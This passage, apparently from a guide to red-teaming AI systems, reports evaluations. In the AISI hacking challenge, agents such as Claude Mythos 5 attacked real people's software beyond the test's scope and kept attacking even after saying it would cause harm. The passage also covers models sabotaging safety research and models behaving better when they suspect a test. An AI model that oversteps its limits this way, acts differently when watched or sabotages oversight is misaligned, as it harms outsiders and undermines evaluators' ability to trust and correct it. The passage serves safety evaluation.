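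Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all failures as equally serious, so it can't rule out a rare catastrophe. They leave groups of interacting agents to future work, because one agent's output may depend on another's and testers would first have to work out how.

### What a model does and what it says

Red-teamers may get different results when they ask a model a question than when they give it a task. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how large the difference can be.

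In July 2026, the UK's AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs. The tests ran with internet access and without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

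The institute was trying to measure hacking skill, as was OpenAI in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in the same month. In both cases, the most important finding was outside what the tests were meant to measure.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the most serious case with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue its task in some runs and asked it directly about the situation in others.

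With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed run. When the additions were combined with an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. A tester who had only asked questions would have concluded that the model understood the limits and would respect them.

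Other models showed the same gap to a lesser extent, but the result depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They also think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue. They say their evidence for the role of training is indirect, because they lacked information about how the developers trained the models.

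To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Four other models did so in 0.3% to 8% of runs, and two never did. Red-teaming thus turned one unexpected finding into a test that anyone at the institute can repeat on the next model. All the scenarios were hacking challenges, so the rates don't measure how these models would behave when checking invoices.

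The payment company can quickly ask a checker whether it would approve a payment to a blocked account, but it should also test the checker by putting such a payment in the middle of a long batch.

### Searches that find nothing

Whether a red team finds a failure depends on how hard and how widely it looks. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 invoices. A test with 1,000 random invoices has a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), yet a company that processes 50,000 invoices a year should expect it about five times. The Good–Turing formula doesn't help when a search finds nothing, because it then divides zero by zero.

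Red-team findings can also change with the test set-up. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. AISI later also tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, and most actively did so in a small share of cases, up to 7% for one model. The later tests covered newer models, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows why a finding of no sabotage needs to be reported with a description of the test.

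Adding testers helps less if they all miss the same things. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), ten AI models looked for known security flaws in real software. With helpful context, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Nine of those 11 were in C programs, where the models generally did worse. A company that used all ten models would have seen plenty of agreement but still missed those 11 flaws.

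### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it suspects that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs across the 100 scenarios. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

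Red-teaming could understate a model's failure rate if the model can detect tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't detect a test and never when it does. If it detects 80% of the tests, the testers will see a failure rate of 2%. In real use, if it never mistakes a real case for a test, the rate would be 10%, five times as high.

Suspicion can distort results in the other direction too. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would have in a real setting. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 said the people it was targeting were simulated, but they were real.
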